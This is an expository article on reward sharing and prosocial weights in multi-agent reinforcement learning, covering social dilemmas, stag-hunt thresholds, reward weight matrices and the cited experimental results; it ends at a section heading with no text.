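# Shared rewards and randomized social preferences as ways to make learning agents cooperate

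## Games, learning agents and the mixing of rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The agents may all share one reward, or one agent's gain may be another's loss. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls a game mixed-motive when each agent has its own reward and has reasons both to cooperate and to compete.

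In mixed-motive games, agents that each maximize their own reward often settle into behavior that leaves all of them worse off than they could be. One remedy is to keep the rules of the game but change the reward each agent learns from, so that an agent also gains when the others do. The designer may fix the weights on the others' rewards, set them equal across a team, use a learning process to find them, or draw new ones at random for every episode.

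### Four payoffs and three dilemmas

Four payoffs describe the simplest mixed-motive games. Two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward for mutual cooperation. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector receives T, the temptation.

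A social dilemma is a game in which each player can gain by acting selfishly, although all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual conditions. Mutual cooperation must be better for a player than mutual defection (R > P), cooperating with a defector (R > S), and an even chance of exploiting the partner or being exploited (2R > T + S). Players must also have at least one of two reasons to defect: greed, when a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (T > R), or fear, when a player who expects the partner to defect does better to defect too (P > S).

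Greed and fear separate the three classic games. The payoffs below are the ones Leibo and colleagues use.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |

The same classification is still in use: *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies it to games in which the two players have different payoffs.

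An action is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. Defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, where it earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In the stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag only together, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag and also for both to play safe. Hunting together is better for both, and neither gains by abandoning it, so the difficulty is reaching that equilibrium. Giving each player a share of the partner's reward can make this easier. Chicken has unequal equilibria, in which one player defects and the other gives way.

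Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define a social dilemma more narrowly, requiring that the group's total reward rise whenever any one player switches from defection to cooperation, whatever the others do. They call a dilemma strict if defection always earns the individual more, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and partial if it does so only against some choices of the others, as in chicken and the stag hunt. Their definition excludes some familiar games, including the version of the stag hunt that Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) used for their first experiments in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. In that game, a player who forages earns 1 regardless of the partner, and a player who hunts alone earns less than 1, so switching from foraging to hunting alone lowers the pair's total. Results about games that meet one definition may therefore not hold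 for games that meet the other.

### How selfish learners end in mutual defection

In a repeated game, the same players meet for many rounds and can base their choices on what happened before. They can use strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A result known as the folk theorem shows that a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end has infinitely many equilibria, some of them cooperative. If the players know which round is last, defection is best in that round, so cooperating in the round before brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

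A Markov game adds a state that changes over time, such as the positions of players and apples on a map. In each state, every agent picks an action, and these actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Agents often see only part of the state. Cooperation is then a property of an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, rather than a single move.

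An independent learner learns from its own training reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Many independent learners use a policy gradient method. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability. After a batch of play, the method adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by high long-run reward become more probable. The update is based on the other agents' current behavior and doesn't account for how they will change in response as they learn too.

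*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed that independent learners can fail to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The game paid each player −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Each agent could remember the previous round, so it could have played tit-for-tat. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent policy gradient learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the payoff for permanent defection. With exact gradients and an added update term for each agent's effect on its partner's next learning step, the average rose to −1.06. The policies were therefore capable of a better outcome, which the ordinary learning rule did not find.

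A more recent paper, *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), explains the drift using a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b. Each strategy consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one for after the partner cooperated and one for after the partner defected. The first minus the second is the strategy's reciprocity. Each extra unit of cooperation costs an agent c and brings back b multiplied by the partner's reciprocity, so cooperating slightly more often raises an agent's payoff only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds c/b. If b is 1 and c is 0.5, the partner's probability of cooperating must be over 50 percentage points higher after cooperation than after defection. Strategies picked at random have a reciprocity of zero on average. Most learners therefore begin with partners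 whose reciprocity is too low, and the gradient lowers both of their probabilities of cooperating.

Mutual defection is common but not inevitable. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish learners that all played one another. The population ended in unconditional defection when every agent had the same learning rate, but when the rates varied, it reached generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. The slow learners had kept their high reciprocity long enough for cooperation to become rewarding. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) varied the partners instead. Their learners collapsed into mutual defection when they trained only against each other, but learned to cooperate when half of their games were against randomly drawn fixed strategies and they were not told which kind of partner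 they faced. Defection returned when the experimenters revealed the partner's identity or strategy at the start.

Because all agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing, which makes learning unstable. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) links this instability to greedy behavior and mutual defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer treat it as largely distinct from the incentives of the game. Even an agent that learned perfectly would defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant. Mixing the rewards changes the incentives but does not stop the environment from changing as the agents learn.

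### Cleanup and Commons Harvest

Much of the experimental work uses two small grid worlds, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents walk around and collect apples worth 1 point each. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes both.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field some distance from a body of water. Waste builds up in the water and slows the apples' growth, and above a certain level of waste no apples grow. Each episode starts slightly above that level, so some agent has to clean before any can eat. Cleaning earns nothing by itself and takes an agent away from the apples. Each agent does best if it stays in the field while others clean, but if they all stay there, none earns anything. Economists call this a public goods problem.

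Commons Harvest requires restraint rather than work. Apples regrow faster when more uneaten apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. The agent that takes an apple gets the whole benefit, while the slower regrowth hurts the entire group.

Neither game has a single action that counts as cooperating, so Hughes and colleagues had to test whether they were social dilemmas. They trained agents in altered versions in which some agents could not clean, or could not pick apples in sparse areas. They then compared what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of other cooperators changed. Both games met the conditions for a social dilemma, and groups of five selfish policy gradient agents did poorly in both.

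Later studies often use the versions of these games in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses seven agents in each game, and apples stop growing in Clean Up once pollution reaches 40%. Willis, Du and colleagues also added selfish agents to Commons Harvest one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the orchard alive, but groups of five to seven quickly ate every apple and nothing grew back. Each agent in a larger group bears a smaller share of the damage it does, so the temptation to over-pick grows with the group.

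### The reward weight matrix

Two kinds of reward need separate names. The game reward of agent j, written rⱼ, is what the rules of the game award to it: apples eaten, or payoffs such as R and T. The training reward of agent i, written r′ᵢ, is the number that its learning algorithm tries to increase. The reward weight matrix W connects the two:

r′ᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ

Row i of W lists the weights that agent i's training reward puts on every agent's game reward, including its own.

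In ordinary selfish learning, each agent trains only on its own game reward, so the reward-mixing matrix is the identity matrix. For two players, Peysakhovich and Lerer train each agent on 1 − α times its own game reward plus α times its partner's, where α is the agent's prosocial weight. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 is selfless. The two players can have different values of α.

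For n agents, Willis and colleagues have each agent keep a fraction s of its own game reward, called the retained share, and split the rest equally among the others. Every diagonal entry of W is then s, and every other entry is (1 − s)/(n − 1). With two players, this is equivalent to the prosocial weight, with s = 1 − α for both. Lowering s to 1/n makes every entry 1/n, which gives the team reward, where every agent trains on the average of all the game rewards.

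Separate teams give W a block pattern, with positive weights inside each team and zeros between teams. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) train agents on a mixture of their own reward, their team's average and the whole population's average, with three weights that add up to one. Any positive weight on the population average makes the weights between teams positive too. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, distinguishes hard teams, whose members share all rewards equally, from soft teams, whose members may value a teammate more or less than themselves. Baker's agents receive a new random matrix of this kind in every episode.

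For example, suppose three agents play a game like Cleanup. Agent 1 eats six apples, agent 2 eats three, and agent 3 cleans the river and eats none. Their game rewards are (6, 3, 0), which total 9. Four matrices turn these game rewards into four sets of training rewards.

| Weights | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Training rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 6, 3, 0 | 9 |
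| Retained share s = 0.6 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 4.2, 3, 1.8 | 9 |
| Team reward | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |
| Soft team of agents 1 and 2, agent 3 alone | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 5.25, 4.5, 0 | 9.75 |

Whether the cleaner learns to clean depends on how its training reward changes when it acts differently, so the positive reward it earns under two of these matrices is not enough by itself. Suppose agent 3 stopped cleaning and ate two apples, and the dirtier river left each of the others with two fewer apples. The game rewards would become (4, 1, 2), with a lower total of 7. A selfish agent 3 would gain from the switch, with its reward rising from 0 to 2, and the same is true when it is alone outside the team. With s = 0.6, its reward would still rise, from 1.8 to 2.2. Only under the team reward would it fall, from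 3 to about 2.33. Partial sharing can therefore be too weak to encourage cleaning, and the amount needed depends on the game.

Each row of W contains the weights that determine one agent's training reward. If these weights are not negative and sum to one, the training reward is a weighted average of the game rewards. It therefore stays between the smallest and the largest of them, and the scale of the learning signal does not grow with the number of agents. Each column shows how much of one agent's game reward goes to each agent. If every column sums to one, the total training reward equals the total game reward. The first three matrices in the table satisfy both conditions. In the soft team, each row sums to one, but the column for agent 1 sums to 1.25 and the column for agent 2 to 0.75. Because agent 1 earns more than agent 2, the total rises from 9 to 9.75 even though the agents collect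 no more apples.

Publications differ in how they orient the matrix. Each row of the transfer matrix in the 2023 paper by Willis and colleagues lists what a player gives away, whereas each row of W lists what an agent receives in its training reward. Their requirement that rows sum to one therefore applies to the columns of W. The matrix for the retained share is symmetric, so its orientation makes no difference.

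An agent can combine its own reward with either the average or the sum of everyone's rewards, and this choice matters more as groups grow. Peysakhovich and Lerer used the average in a five-player game because, with the sum and many players, an agent would come to ignore its own reward. If an agent puts a weight of 0.5 on its own reward and 0.5 on the average, which includes its own reward, then in a group of five its own reward has a total weight of 0.6 and each other agent's has 0.1. In a group of 101, the weights are about 0.505 and 0.005. The others together never count for more than half, but each has almost no weight in a large group, so the agent has little reason to help just one of them. If the agent uses the sum instead, its own reward has a total weight of 1 and each other agent's has 0.5 at any group size, so the others together count for 2 in a group of five and 50 in a group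 of 101.

For a pure team reward, the choice between the sum and the average matters less. The sum is n times the average, so both rank all outcomes in the same order and differ only in scale, which affects the size of the learning steps.

### Training signals and contracts

The same matrix can describe two different arrangements. In one, a designer changes the rewards used in training. Agent 1 in the example still eats six apples, but its learning algorithm receives a reward of 4.2. The agents transfer nothing to each other, so the columns of W need not sum to one. This is a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to an agent's reward to encourage certain behavior. Peysakhovich and Lerer, Radke and colleagues, and Baker use the matrix in this way. This arrangement suits a developer who controls the agents' training.

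The other arrangement is a contract. Before the game starts, the agents commit to pass on fixed fractions of what they will earn, and agent 1 actually receives 4.2. Willis and colleagues have this case in mind. They argue that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt an artificial concern for others, but may well agree to a transfer that leaves it better off once the others change their behavior. A contract requires more than the first arrangement, because the agents need a common currency that they all value equally and a way to enforce the agreement. The columns of W must also sum to one, since agents cannot hand out more than they have earned.

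In both cases the measure of success is the original game reward. Training rewards are a poor measure because changing the weights alone can raise them, as happened with the soft team. Melting Pot scores a group by its per-capita return, the average of the game rewards that its members collect over an episode. Willis and colleagues use the sum. Baker removes the mixing for the test, so the agents play the original game with the identity matrix and no uncertainty about it. Any cooperation that remains comes from what they learned in training. Totals and averages don't show how equally rewards are spread, since game rewards of (6, 3, 0) and (3, 3, 3) score the same. For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues therefore tracked equality as well as how much the group collected.

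## How caring about a partner's reward changes the outcome of a stag hunt

Joint hunting is already an equilibrium of the stag hunt, so new training rewards only have to make learning more likely to end there. Peysakhovich and Lerer worked out when this happens in a family of two-player games called generalized stag hunts. If both players hunt, each earns h. If only one hunts, the hunter earns g and the forager earns c. If both forage, each earns m.

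| Agent's action | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | h | g |
| Forage | c | m |

A game belongs to the family if h > c ≥ m > g. Because h > c and m > g, a player who switches alone gets less, whether both were hunting or both were foraging. Because c ≥ m, a forager loses nothing when the partner hunts, so only the hunter loses from a failed hunt.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

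Joint hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it pays both players more than joint foraging. Risk dominance, a concept from the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten, compares how much the players lose by departing from each equilibrium. A player loses h − c by abandoning a joint hunt, and m − g by abandoning joint foraging to hunt alone. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the two players' losses at each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Suppose h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −4. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for hunting and 5 × 5 = 25 for foraging, so foraging is risk-dominant even though it pays half as much.

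Risk dominance matters because learners start out unsure of each other. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's model, each agent begins with a belief p, the probability it gives to its partner hunting. It takes the action that is better under that belief, then raises p if the partner hunted and lowers it if the partner foraged. A selfish agent hunts if

p·h + (1 − p)·g ≥ p·c + (1 − p)·m.

With the payoffs above, this requires p to be at least 5/6. If both agents start with p above 5/6, they hunt, see each other hunt and become more confident. If both start below it, they forage and become more doubtful. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on how fast each changes its belief. When every starting belief between 0 and 1 is equally likely, both agents start below the threshold about 69% of the time (25/36) and both start above it about 3% of the time (1/36).

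Foraging is risk-dominant whenever this threshold is above one half. (A footnote in the paper reverses this inequality by mistake.) Peysakhovich and Lerer cite older results in evolutionary game theory showing that large populations with rare mutations settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if another equilibrium gives everyone a higher reward. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) likewise explains that simple learners that occasionally act at random may end up at the safe outcome because of what a player loses when its partner deviates.

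Policy gradient learners face the same threshold. A selfish agent's probability of hunting rises only while its partner's is above 5/6. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) proved an upper bound on the probability that such learners reach joint hunting from random starting policies. If ε = (h − c)/(m − g) is less than 1, the bound is (2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²). Here ε is 1/5 and the bound is 31%, which equals the share of starting points at which at least one agent's probability of hunting is above 5/6. Tang and colleagues also ran proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy gradient method, on stag hunts in which the penalty for hunting alone ranged from 5 to 100 points. The agents rarely reached joint hunting, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

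### The threshold with a prosocial weight

Now let a share α of the agent's training reward, its prosocial weight, come from its partner's game reward. Nothing changes when both players take the same action, because they earn the same amount. The weight matters only when they fail to coordinate. Hunting alone is now worth (1 − α)g + αc to the agent, and foraging while the partner hunts is worth (1 − α)c + αg. The agent therefore hunts if

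p·h + (1 − p)·((1 − α)g + αc) ≥ p·((1 − α)c + αg) + (1 − p)·m.

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold

p* = ((m − g) − α(c − g)) / (h + m − g − c).

The denominator does not contain α, and c − g is positive, so p* falls in a straight line as α rises. It reaches zero at

α* = (m − g)/(c − g).

From that weight on, hunting is at least as good as foraging whatever the partner does.

With h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −4, the threshold is (5 − 5α)/6, which falls from 5/6 at α = 0 to 5/12 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.5, an agent values each outcome at the average of the two players' rewards. This raises the value of hunting alone from −4 to −1.5, because the partner gets 1, and lowers the value of foraging while the partner hunts from 1 to −1.5, because the partner gets −4. If both agents have α = 0.5, they both start below the threshold 17% of the time, down from 69%, and both start above it 34% of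 the time, up from 3%. In the remaining 49% of cases, they start on opposite sides of the threshold and the outcome depends on the learning rule.

Equal concern therefore enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting but doesn't guarantee that learning ends there. In this game α* is 1, so only an agent that ignores its own reward would always be willing to hunt. Even that agent would be indifferent if it were certain that its partner was foraging, because the partner earns 1 either way.

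Whether two agents who weigh their own and each other's rewards equally will always hunt depends on how a lone hunter changes the pair's total reward. Equal concern makes hunting the best choice against every partner only if g + c is at least 2m, meaning that the total does not fall when one of two foragers switches to hunting. In the version of the stag hunt that Leibo and colleagues use, with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, the total rises from 2 to 3, so these agents would always hunt, and α* is only 1/3. In the example with g = −4, the total falls from 2 to −3, so an agent with equal concern still has a good reason not to hunt alone. Even so, the threshold for such an agent is always below one half, so equal concern makes joint hunting risk-dominant in every generalized stag hunt. Finding how much sharing guarantees cooperation in larger groups requires a separate calculation.

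Peysakhovich and Lerer prove the general result that the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows with either player's prosocial weight, and that if either weight is high enough, learning from any uncertain starting belief leads to joint hunting. The proof combines the formula for p* with a check that the new training rewards add no bad equilibrium. Joint hunting remains an equilibrium at every α because it gives both players their highest possible reward. Mismatched play is never an equilibrium because a player who forages while the partner hunts always does better by joining in. Joint foraging may stop being an equilibrium, which only makes joint hunting easier to reach.

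The theorem extends to symmetric games with more than two actions if the players must choose the same action to reach a stable outcome and any two actions form a generalized stag hunt by themselves. For a sufficiently prosocial player, the action with the best joint outcome is then at least as good as any other, and the player's partner does best by choosing the same action.

### How one prosocial agent moves a selfish partner

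The theorem requires only one player to be prosocial, which matters to a designer who controls only one of the two agents. The partner's threshold doesn't change, but the partner learns from the other agent's behavior, and a prosocial agent hunts more often.

Suppose agent 1 has α = 0.5 and agent 2 is selfish, so their thresholds for hunting are 5/12 and 5/6. Both start with a belief of 0.7 that the other will hunt. Two selfish agents would forage from the first round, but here agent 1 hunts. Agent 2 sees this and raises its belief, while agent 1 sees agent 2 forage and lowers its own. If the beliefs change at the same speed, agent 2's passes 5/6 when agent 1's is about 0.57, which is still above 5/12. From then on both hunt, and agent 1 gets a game reward of 2 per round instead of the 1 it would get by foraging. A designer interested only in agent 1's game reward can therefore benefit from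 training it to care about agent 2's.

The attempt fails if the starting belief is 0.5. Agent 1's belief drops below 5/12 when agent 2's has reached only about 0.58, and both go back to foraging after agent 1 has lost reward on several lone hunts. A higher α would let agent 1 keep hunting longer.

The idea that altruistic rewards can replace strategic reasoning in a stag hunt predates Peysakhovich and Lerer's work. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) simulated pairs of hunters that modeled each other's goals to different depths. Shallow reasoners caught rabbits separately, while deeper reasoners hunted the stag together. Yoshida and colleagues then showed that hunters with no model of each other's goals would behave like the deeper reasoners at equilibrium if they were rewarded for reaching states that benefit the partner. Away from equilibrium, the two kinds of hunter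 differ because one that reasons about its partner changes strategy when the partner does. To find the altruistic rewards, Yoshida and colleagues first had to solve the game for deep reasoners. Peysakhovich and Lerer, who cite this work, instead used a single fixed weight on the partner's reward and analyzed its effect on learning.

### Matrix games, networks and the weakest link

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested the theorem on policy gradient learners, which hold no explicit beliefs. They kept h = 2 and c = m = 1 and varied g. They trained each pair for 400 rounds, measured its behavior over the last 50, and averaged the results of 300 independent pairs for each setting. Each agent had a prosocial weight of either 0 or 0.5. Selfish pairs did poorly, and they did worse as the penalty for hunting alone grew. Prosocial weights made joint hunting more common but did not guarantee it, as the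 formula predicts for this game. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. One prosocial agent also helped in an earlier version of the experiment, which used 2,000 rounds and a 5% chance of a random action.

Groups of five agents then played on a network. In each round, every agent chose one action and used it in the stag hunt with all its neighbors. In the star network, four outer agents were each connected only to a central one. Making just the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. In the fully connected network, where everyone played everyone, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

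The threshold explains why the star and the fully connected network differ. When an agent's reward is the average over its neighbors, p can stand for the share of neighbors that hunt. A selfish agent at the edge of the star has one neighbor, the center, so if the center hunts, that share is 100%. In the fully connected network, each agent has four neighbors. With g = −4, a selfish agent needs at least 5/6 of its neighbors to hunt, which means all four, and one prosocial agent can't meet that threshold by itself.

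Prosociality failed most clearly in the weak-link game, which economists use to study teams whose output depends on their least diligent member. Five players each choose an effort level from 0 to 5. Each receives A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. If A is greater than 1, any level that all five choose is an equilibrium, and everyone does best at 5. Over 100 runs per setting, the groups coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high.

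Prosocial weights seem to do so little here because extra effort early in training will probably benefit nobody. Raising one's effort by one unit helps only if everyone else is already working harder, because otherwise the lowest effort stays the same. Let q be the probability that the increase lifts the minimum. A selfish agent gains if qA is greater than 1. A prosocial agent that puts half its weight on the group average counts each unit of its own costs as 0.6, so it gains if qA is greater than 0.6. At the start of training, efforts are close to random. The chance that all four others choose at least 3 is then 1 in 16, so a selfish agent would need A above 16 to gain from moving from 2 to 3, and a prosocial one would still need A above 9.6. Moving from 4 to 5 helps only if all four others choose 5, which has a 1 in 1,296 chance.

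### Four games that unfold over time

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained agents on Markov games, where hunting is a policy that the agents must discover. Three of these games took place on a 5 × 5 grid with two agents. They named one of the three Harvest, but it is called the plant game here to distinguish it from Commons Harvest, a different game.

| Game | Joint option | Safe option | What can go wrong |
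|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | Step on the stag together for 5 points each | Pick plants worth 1 point | An agent that meets the stag alone loses g points |
| Plant game | Let a plant mature, after which picking it gives both agents 2 points | Pick it young for 1 point | The partner takes the plant while it is young |
| Escalation | Keep stepping on lit squares together for 1 point each per step | Stop after a few steps | The agent whose partner breaks off loses points in proportion to the length of the streak |
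| Escalation Pong | Keep a ball in play for 1 point each per hit | Drop the ball early | The player whose partner drops the ball loses points in proportion to the number of hits |

The grid agents were neural networks that took an image of the board as input. They trained for 200,000 episodes in Markov Stag Hunt and the plant game and 500,000 in Escalation. The Pong agents learned from screen pixels over 380,000 games. In each game, Peysakhovich and Lerer varied the risk, for instance by changing the penalty for meeting the stag alone or how long plants stayed young. They compared one agent's game reward when neither agent was prosocial, when only that agent was, and when both were.

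As in the matrix game, agents generally coordinated less when risk was higher and more when they had prosocial weights. The effect was weakest in Markov Stag Hunt and in the plant game at extremely high risk. In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed gradually with risk and prosociality because agents can cooperate for slightly longer or shorter streaks. Results shifted more abruptly in the other two games, where the main options are to cooperate always or never.

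Having one prosocial agent helped in the plant game but hardly at all in Markov Stag Hunt. The difference comes from what untrained agents encounter while moving at random. In the plant game, they often pick mature plants by accident, especially if plants are mature for much of their lives, and so learn that mature plants give more reward. If one agent then learns to wait, it gives its partner the experience to easily learn the same.

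In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag moves toward the nearest agent. A joint catch requires the other agent to reach the same square at the same moment, which seldom happens through random movement. The agent being chased usually meets the stag alone and loses points, so even a prosocial agent learns to stay away before it has seen the benefit of a joint catch. When both agents are prosocial, the second also has a reason to come over, since joining the hunt spares its partner the loss. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away from the agents instead, the agents never learned to hunt it. The basins of attraction therefore depend not only on the payoffs at the two equilibria but also on the chance of discovering the joint policy, which can depend on the design of the neural network.

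Later experiments by Tang and colleagues support this limit on shared rewards. In their Monster-Hunt game, which closely resembles Markov Stag Hunt, each agent gains 5 points for a joint catch, loses 2 for meeting the monster alone and gains 2 for an apple. Agents with a shared reward still fell well short of the best strategy. Tang and colleagues had more success when they trained separate pairs of agents on randomly altered payoffs, tested each pair in the original game and then trained the best pair further on the original rewards. For the matrix stag hunt, they proved that N random draws of payoffs find joint hunting with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, however severe the penalty in the original game. With ten draws, the probability is over 99%.

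They also tested two agents in a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two cells can surround their prey together, but the larger may then eat its partner. With a penalty for losing mass, the best of the training rewards drawn was fully shared. Further training on each agent's own reward then raised the average score from 3.8 to 4.3. A designer can also remove the sharing in a stag hunt once both agents hunt, because neither then gains by stopping. Without the penalty, the best reward drawn had no sharing and removed the bonus for eating the partner. Full sharing in this setting led the smaller agent to hunt rarely and wait in a corner for the larger one to eat it.

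### When a prosocial weight backfires

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a game may not be a stag hunt, or may contain parts that are not. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, an agent with α = 0.5 values cooperating with a defector at 2 and joint defection at 1. It also prefers cooperating with a cooperator, so it cooperates whatever its partner does. A selfish partner defects and earns 4, while the prosocial agent earns 0. If both had been selfish, each would have earned 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that agents in such games use conditional strategies, which withhold cooperation from partners that defect.

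Even in a true stag hunt, caring about a partner's reward can leave an agent worse off if the partner can't learn to hunt. With Leibo and colleagues' payoffs, an agent with α = 0.5 keeps hunting beside a partner that always forages, because it values hunting alone at 1.5 and joint foraging at 1. Its own game reward is 0 every time, while a selfish agent would switch to foraging and get 1.

Weights above 0.5 can also leave the pair worse off in total, because an agent that values its partner's reward more than its own may give up a large reward to give its partner a small one. At 0.5 or below, it accepts a loss only if the pair's total rises, which is why Peysakhovich and Lerer used only 0 and 0.5 in the experiments. They also note that counting a partner's reward can make the training signal noisier and slow learning, particularly when the agent's actions have little effect on that reward.

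### Other ways to reach joint hunting

Wang and colleagues object that the method assumes someone can force agents to be prosocial. They left the agents selfish and allowed each to add a gift to either action, taken from its own reward. A gift always lowers the giver's reward in a one-shot game, so no agent gives at equilibrium, and the game keeps the same equilibria. During training, however, gifts can make hunting less risky for the agent that receives them. In both their analysis and their experiments with deep Q-networks, which learn the value of each action, selfish agents reached joint hunting more often when they could give gifts. A temporary reduction in risk can therefore be enough, without permanent concern for the partner.

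Changing agents' attitude to risk can also lead them to cooperate. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that, in large populations, sufficiently risk-seeking learners settle in the long run on the equilibrium with the higher reward, and sufficiently risk-averse learners on the one that better protects them from a partner's worst action. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) found the same trade-off in a stag hunt played over time. Pairs with low risk aversion reached team returns near 60, while highly risk-averse pairs stayed near 20. When the experimenters made a partner's behavior noisy, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply, but the risk-averse agents' returns did not. A prosocial weight exposes an agent to the same kind of loss, because it makes the agent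 willing to hunt at lower odds of its partner joining, but the agent still loses as much game reward when it hunts alone.

Some learning algorithms need no such help when the game is forgiving. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) reports that three algorithms reached joint hunting in all 30 runs of a stag hunt with h = 5, c = 3, m = 2 and g = 0, while the others it compared did so less consistently. A selfish agent in that game needs only a 1/2 chance that its partner will hunt to justify hunting, compared with 5/6 in the example with g = −4, so success there is weak evidence about games with a heavy penalty for hunting alone.

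Concern for fairness would help less in a stag hunt than concern for the partner's reward. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines the two and reports more mutual cooperation in public goods games. In a stag hunt, though, an agent that dislikes inequality in either direction has an added reason not to leave its partner hunting alone, but also an added reason not to hunt alone itself. If it subtracts half of any gap between the two rewards, its threshold in the g = −4 game falls only from 0.83 to 0.68, whereas giving both rewards equal weight lowers it to 0.42.

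### What an agent must know about its partner

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) models a population that evolves the weight each member puts on the other player's payoff. Members play an equilibrium of the game with payoffs weighted this way, but reproduce according to their actual payoffs. In a stag hunt, members with a weight above (P − S)/(T − S), which is the critical weight α* in other symbols, always cooperate, and those below it cooperate only with partners that do. Mutants that care about others can invade a selfish population, so the weight need not come from a designer.

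Their model assumes that each player can see how altruistic the other is. This assumption is stronger than Peysakhovich and Lerer's, and it helps a prosocial player persuade a selfish partner to hunt. A selfish partner that can tell the other player will always hunt can hunt from the first round, while one that sees only actions may need many rounds of evidence, during which the prosocial player loses reward by hunting alone.

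A prosocial agent's training reward includes what its partner earns, so that amount has to be known or estimated. A designer running a simulation can read it off, but a designer who controls only one agent may have no access to it. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested agents that estimate it. Each agent learned to predict its own rewards from its observations and actions, then applied the same model to the observations and actions of the others. The agents learned to cooperate in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Escape Room, a game in which some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave. In Escape Room and Clean Up, the best of them matched agents that saw the others' true rewards. In Commons Harvest, agents that saw true rewards earned more in total, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

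The method addresses the same missing information in these games, although they are social dilemmas rather than matrix stag hunts. It works most directly when all agents value the same events equally, as the two players do in a generalized stag hunt. If they value events differently, the agent estimates what it would have earned in its partner's place. The method requires access to the partner's observations and actions during training. For a purely benevolent preference, which rewards an agent when the others do well, Mohamed and colleagues got better results by using the estimates to weight the policy updates than by adding them to the training reward.

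## How much reward must be shared before cooperation pays

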